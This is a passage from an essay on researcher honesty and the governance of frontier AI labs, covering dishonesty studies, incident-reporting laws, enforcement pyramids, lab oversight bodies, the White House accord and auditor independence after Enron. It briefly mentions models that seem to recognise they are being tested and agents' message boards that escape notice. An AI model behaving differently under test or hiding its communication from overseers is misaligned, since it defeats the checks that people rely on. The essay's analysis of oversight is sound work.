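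*Many faces of bankers' identity* (Vranka and Houdek, 2015) reports that bank employees who had been thinking about their job claimed to win 58.2% of their coin tosses, compared with 51.6% for the other bank employees. Honest players would win about half, so these figures suggest that the first group misreported roughly one losing toss in six, and the second roughly one in thirty. Cohn and colleagues blamed the culture of banking, since questions about work did not have this effect on employees in other industries.

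Vranka and Houdek doubted that the experiment could support such a bold conclusion. Questions about a job in a bank may make people think about money, or about how others expect bankers to behave, and either could affect what they report. Later results also cast doubt on the conclusion. Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with several hundred bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and in 2019 reported no significant increase in dishonesty. *Investigating Dishonesty* found that people who did a similar task in a financial setting cheated no more than those who did it in a neutral one, though its participants were not bankers.

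The original result may still be true of that one bank, because cultures differ between companies. But it can't support a general claim that banking makes people dishonest, and it is even weaker evidence about AI labs. It would also be a mistake to assume that working among people who constantly talk about safety makes a researcher more honest.

High pay might limit how well these findings apply to labs. In 2019 Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 experiments in which people could lie for money without anyone finding out. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained, and larger payments made little difference. That is encouraging, but the largest payments were tiny compared with a frontier researcher's shares. The temptation is also different, because participants could gain a fixed sum by lying, while a researcher who tells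 the truth about a test could lose her job and the shares she hasn't yet earned.

### Why engineers don't act on their concerns

Experiments on honesty mostly present one person with a tempting choice, but technology workers say in interviews that they often know what they think is right and don't feel able to do it.

In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. The concerns ranged from individual features to whole products, such as weapons. Some of the workers had raised objections, refused tasks or left. Others held back because they needed the income, because their right to stay in the country depended on their job, or because their employer rewarded people for shipping products. The participants were all willing to talk about ethics, so the study can't show how common such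 concerns are. But it helps explain McNamara's null result, since a code adds little if people lack power rather than advice.

Sanna Ali and colleagues found something similar the same year when they interviewed people who promote ethics inside technology companies. Their employers had published principles, but product launches took priority and the ethics teams had few ways to measure success. Staff who pressed an ethical objection put their careers at some risk, and workers from minority backgrounds felt that risk more strongly.

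Many frontier researchers have savings and could find another job within days, so fear of losing income is less likely to silence them than the engineers in these studies. But a visa can still tie a well-paid researcher to her employer, and a researcher with a strong reputation may still lose her job, as the dismissed OpenAI researchers' dispute with the company showed. Frontier researchers also face at least as much pressure to launch on time as those engineers did. Better recruitment wouldn't remove this pressure, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character.

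### Whether companies keep their promises

Companies make promises too, and outsiders can check some of them. In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies, including commitments on outside testing, security and research on risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

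Those scores show that companies which made the same public promises later disclosed very different amounts. They are only an approximate measure of compliance, because a company may protect its model weights well but have good reasons not to describe how, or may publish a long policy and not follow it. A score based on the 2023 commitments would also miss promises that companies made elsewhere and later withdrew, such as Anthropic's pledge to pause.

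California's frontier law is too new to show much about whether the same companies do better when the duty is law, but an older AI law gives reason for caution. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law let employers decide for themselves whether their tool was covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken it. A lab has similar freedom if it decides for itself whether an event counts as a safety incident.

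A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of the trial's end. Andrew Prayle and colleagues compared trials completed in 2009 and found that 22% of those covered by the law had met this deadline, compared with 10% of the others. The two groups of trials differed in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues looked again in 2020, after regulators had clarified the rules. Of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The Food and Drug Administration could fine late sponsors but had not yet fined any.

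A legal duty therefore seems to have helped, although most sponsors still missed the deadline when nobody punished them. Officials should find deadlines easier to enforce at frontier labs, because there are only a few to check. But the trial registry could show at once which results were missing, whereas a lab can submit a report on time that looks complete but leaves out three odd runs.

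## Designing institutions for both good and bad motives

Anyone who writes rules for AI developers has to assume something about their motives before knowing which developers the assumption fits. A regulator who assumes that a lab is honest may accept a report that leaves out three runs with odd results, while one who assumes dishonesty may annoy an honest lab into doing only what the law requires.

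### Hume's knaves

The pessimistic assumption goes back at least to Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), which repeats a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave who pursues only his private interest. Hume didn't believe people were like this, and found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" but "false in fact".

His explanation was that people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains individuals, but a party member can count on his own side's approval for anything that helps it. An assembly also decides by majority, so if most members are selfish, it acts as if nobody in it cared about the public. Labs have at least the first of these problems. A researcher who delays a launch inconveniences everyone she works with, and nobody will complain if she leaves unusual runs in the log without reporting them.

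Hume also described how members' private interests can restrain a group, a check that labs mostly lack. The House of Commons could have taken all power for itself, but he thought it held back because individual members wanted offices that the crown could give them. Lab employees who own shares get richer when the company does, so their private interests work against restraint.

### Pettit's reply

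In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice*, a chapter in a volume edited by Robert Goodin, Pettit (1996) asked which institutional designs follow from the economists' view that people act on their own interests. As Coates explains in a review of the volume, Pettit counted social acceptance among those interests. He also thought that people often act well without weighing costs and benefits.

Penalties harsh enough to deter knaves can undermine good motives. Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, describes several ways Pettit thought this could happen. A heavy new penalty can make people consider an act that had never seemed an option, and lead honest people to think that others must be cheating. A worker who has to watch the clock under threat of punishment also learns when he could slip away unnoticed. Severe penalties may also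 keep conscientious people out of an occupation.

If a law fined evaluators $100,000 for every suspicious run they failed to report, some would report everything, and officials would have to search thousands of harmless runs. Others would learn which runs inspectors were unlikely to find and leave those unreported. Careful evaluators with good offers elsewhere might leave the work to people who worried less. The experiments on fines and controls only partly support these fears, but they give no reason to dismiss them.

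Pettit recommended screening before punishing. Courts, for example, let each side reject a juror who has an interest in the outcome, without accusing the juror of anything. A lab could screen its evaluators in the same way. If an evaluator owns $4 million of the lab's shares, and reporting the three runs would cause a ten-day delay that lowers the share price by 5%, reporting them would cost her $200,000. The lab could remove this conflict by using cash instead of shares to pay whoever signs the test report. Screening can also give evaluators a good option, such as a direct line to the board.

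The next step after screening is to use mild sanctions that don't insult the people they apply to, and to reserve severe ones for persistent offenders. This is convincing advice about individuals, but Hume's argument was about groups, and a company has no conscience that a fine could undermine. Legislators can therefore plan for the possibility that a company is ruthless without treating every evaluator who works there as a suspect.

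### The enforcement pyramid

Pettit's idea of holding severe sanctions in reserve comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), draws on Braithwaite's study of nursing-home inspections. It proposes a pyramid of sanctions in which officials start at the bottom, move up a level only when the current one fails, and become friendly again once the company cooperates.

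A late incident report shows how this might work. From January 2027, Illinois will require labs to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). In a hypothetical case, a lab learns the facts on a Monday morning and reports them a week later, four days after the deadline.

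| Level | Sanction | What officials do about the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | They ask what went wrong and agree with the lab on who will file the next report |
| 2 | Warning letter | The next report is late too, so they put the breach and its consequences in writing |
| 3 | Civil penalty | After a third late report, they seek a fine |
| 4 | Criminal prosecution | Executives falsify the date of a fourth incident, and prosecutors charge them |
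| 5 | Suspension | The lab may not release new models until outsiders have checked its reporting |
| 6 | Loss of licence | The lab goes on hiding incidents and loses the right to develop frontier models |

Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end at the first level, because companies cooperate more readily when they know that harsher penalties come next. A regulator that can only revoke licences has little leverage over minor violations, because labs know that it would not close them over a late form. If a regulator can impose only small fines, a rich company could keep paying them and continue to break the rules.

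The state laws on frontier AI mostly stop at the third level. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. No American lab needs a licence to train a model, so officials cannot punish a lab by suspending its licence. The federal government did force Anthropic to suspend some models in June 2026, but the state laws include no steps leading up to such a measure. The European Commission has broader powers. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing.

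Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite saw safety directors at coal mines take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask him to insist on it. A nursing-home administrator said of the inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." A researcher whose manager has told her to forget three odd runs could use an inspector in the same way. Regulation would then work partly by giving her professional conscience more effect.

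Officials can also reward companies for reporting their own violations. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered lower penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct them, as Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) explains. Suppose a lab discovers that it never reported an incident. The fine is $3 million, and officials have a one-in-five chance of finding out. Staying silent costs the lab $600,000 on average, so if it cares only about money, it will confess only if the discount exceeds 80%. If officials treat deliberate silence as a second violation with its own $3 million fine, silence costs $1.2 million on average and a discount of just over 60% is enough.

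The pyramid works better for late reports than for dangerous launches. Tena-Sánchez recounts an objection from the environmental policy scholars Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky that starting gently is a bad strategy when a breach could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Braithwaite accepts this, and gives the example of a hijacker who is about to kill more hostages. Similarly, an official who learns that a lab is about to release a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon shouldn't start by sending a letter.

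Gunningham and Grabosky recommend triggers, such as random inspections and independent audits, that alert officials well before any harm occurs. A second test in which a model seems to recognise that it is being tested could be one such trigger. Some categories in California's incident law require actual harm, so they cannot provide this early warning.

### What an institution is for

Nursing home inspectors in Braithwaite's study often told managers that both sides wanted better care for the residents. One inspector admitted that this wasn't true of everyone, but pointed out that no manager could openly say she cared only about profit. The tactic works because everyone agrees on what a nursing home is for.

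The philosopher Seumas Miller bases a theory of institutions on a similar idea in *The Moral Foundations of Social Institutions* (2010). He defines an institution by the collective good its members should produce together. Universities, for example, should produce and pass on knowledge, and police forces should protect people's rights. The duties of each role depend on what it contributes to that good. Even in business, Miller treats profit as a means of supplying people with things they need at a reasonable price. People can therefore corrupt an institution by undermining its purpose, even if they don't break the law.

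On this account, an evaluation team exists to find out what a model can do. A manager corrupts the team by telling it to choose tests the model will pass, whether or not a statute forbids this. The theory also explains why the researcher should care about three runs that no rule covers.

It is harder to say what good a whole lab should produce. Anthropic's public-benefit purpose assumes that someone should develop advanced AI, but some of the company's critics think nobody should be building such systems yet. Miller can't settle this by consulting mission statements, because a company can write a good one and not follow it.

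### Ethics instead of law

Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, argued in a 2018 essay, "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation", that companies and governments were offering vague ethical commitments in place of binding rules and choosing whichever principles suited them. His conditions for taking such commitments seriously include independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when they conflict with the law.

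In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then disbanded the council less than two weeks later, after employees protested against one of the members. The employees may have been right about that member, but a council has little power to restrain a company that can abolish it so easily.

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, accepted much of this criticism in "From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing" (2020), but objected when critics treated ethics itself as worthless. She argued that moral philosophy remains useful for judging technology, including companies' ethics programmes. Someone who calls a programme a sham needs some idea of what a sincere one would look like.

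In her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave another reason not to rely on law alone. She argued that Britain's growing system of targets and audits was damaging the work it was supposed to check. Doctors, teachers and police officers had to spend time on records instead of on the people they served, and they had reason to aim at whatever the auditors measured. O'Neill wanted "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the substance of the work.

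An evaluator could easily work under the kind of system O'Neill criticised, completing every form that a statute requires while leaving the three runs unreported in the log. Wagner's complaint is about who controls a company's ethics, and O'Neill's is about whether inspectors understand what they inspect, so one can accept both. A lab needs a checker who can interpret the logs and is free to report their contents.

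### Who can dismiss the checker

Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party joins the state and the company. But a company can also control a third party, by dismissing it or withholding information from it. Current arrangements differ a great deal in how far they allow a company to do either.

| Checker | Can the lab dismiss it? | Can the lab keep information from it? |
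|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Managers can't, but stockholders may be able to change its powers | Yes, in practice |
| A board's safety committee | Managers usually can't, but the board or those who elect it can | Yes, in practice |
| Evaluators working inside a lab | Yes, if the arrangement is voluntary | With difficulty, while they have access |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Yes | Yes, unless a contract or statute says otherwise |
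| Auditors under Illinois law | Yes, by hiring another firm for the next audit | Not lawfully |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors through a class of shares that carries no right to profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but directors it has chosen could. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports.

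The Trust is well protected against ordinary investors but perhaps less so against the founders. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would choose their own successors, but that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without their consent. If a similar provision still applies, the Trust's protection against the founders depends largely on whether their 50.1% of the votes on general matters counts towards that supermajority. According to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company's share prospectus also provides for a time when the Trust's special shares no longer exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The trustees can also have the right to choose directors without knowing what is in a log file.

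Safety committees have the same weakness. Anthropic's consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It helps that neither is an Anthropic executive, but they can't read test logs every week and must rely on what others send them. KSL.com also reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations, so an executive will help select some of the people who oversee executives.

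OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general lets its safety committee halt a release. That power is of little use if warnings don't reach the committee, and the early sighting of the agents' message board shows how easily a warning can get lost inside a lab. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois law addresses this problem by requiring large developers to give monthly updates on a concern to the employee who raised it, and a quarterly summary to their officers and directors.

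Evaluators with access like an employee's, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, can read the logs themselves, so it is much harder to hide things from them. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the lab can end it. Ending it openly would be embarrassing, but a lab could more quietly answer questions slowly or narrow access the following year, so an evaluator who hopes to return has some reason to soften criticism. These evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, and the October dismissals at OpenAI may have made staff more cautious. A fixed term of several years that the lab could not cut short would solve part of the problem.

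On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the next day. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is a single page long. Each company promises four layers of checks:

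1. Technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent board committee that receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

It is sensible to send the auditor's findings to directors as well as managers. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose an auditor whose methods it likes.

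Trump called the accord "morally binding". It could be, since a company that breaks a public promise may do wrong even if no court can punish it. But the president could release the companies from their promise if they made it to him, though not if they made it to the public. If they did make it to the public, a statute would be a much clearer way for the public to hold them to it.

Illinois has such a statute, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor is entitled to all necessary materials, but no state body has an explicit right to see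 the unredacted report. The lab therefore can't lawfully hide the three runs from an auditor who asks for them, but officials might never read what the auditor wrote about them. The lab can also look for a more lenient auditor after a harsh report.

California has focused on the auditors. KION reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, while AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. A registry lets the state track who does this work and could make it harder for a lab to hire a firm with no reputation to lose.

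### Auditors and the lesson of Enron

These laws are creating an occupation that barely exists yet. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. NetChoice was trying to stop the bill, so it had an interest in making audits look impossible. But some people who sell audits are worried too. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors, although her firm provides AI assurance and might gain from stricter requirements.

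Accountants had standards, licences and codes of ethics long before the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had kept huge debts out of its accounts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it audited strictly. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on accounting standards, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off its work for the company.

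Accounting rules didn't prevent this, and in one respect they helped Enron. The rules then let a company leave certain partnerships out of its accounts if outsiders supplied at least 3% of their capital and met some other conditions. Enron's managers designed partnerships to just meet the 3% requirement, though some fell short of it. An AI lab could similarly adjust its tests until a model scored just below a danger threshold.

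Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Until then, the large audit firms had reviewed each other, and Deloitte had given Andersen a favourable review around the time Enron collapsed.

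AI legislators could copy most of this, along with an older rule about dismissing auditors. An American listed company that changes its auditor must promptly announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, which then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A lab under such a rule could still replace a strict auditor, but regulators and rival labs would know and could ask why.

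Accountants also have to wait a year before taking certain senior financial jobs at a company they have audited. That rule would be harder to copy in AI, because so few people understand frontier models that a waiting period might keep good evaluators out of auditing. Without one, though, an auditor may hesitate to criticise a lab she hopes to join.

Better oversight alone didn't make accountants honest. By 2022, the public inspection board had existed for nearly two decades. That year, the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $100 million after American regulators found that many of its auditors had cheated on exams over several years, including the ethics exam they needed for their licences. The firm had also withheld evidence of the cheating from investigators.

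An AI auditor will face a choice similar to the researcher's. Under Illinois law she must judge whether the lab has "substantially complied" with the statute. She could confirm that the lab ran its sixty tests, kept the logs and compared the score with the threshold without reading any of the runs. A professional code could require her to read some of the logs herself, to refuse to sign if the lab limited what she saw, and to pass on her doubts to the next auditor.

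A defender of the full-capture view might prefer government inspectors, whom a lab could neither choose nor dismiss, to private auditors. Bank supervisors already work this way, and the change would remove much of the conflict of interest. But an inspector who finds the three runs must still decide whether to spend the next week investigating them, and her superiors are unlikely to find out if she doesn't.
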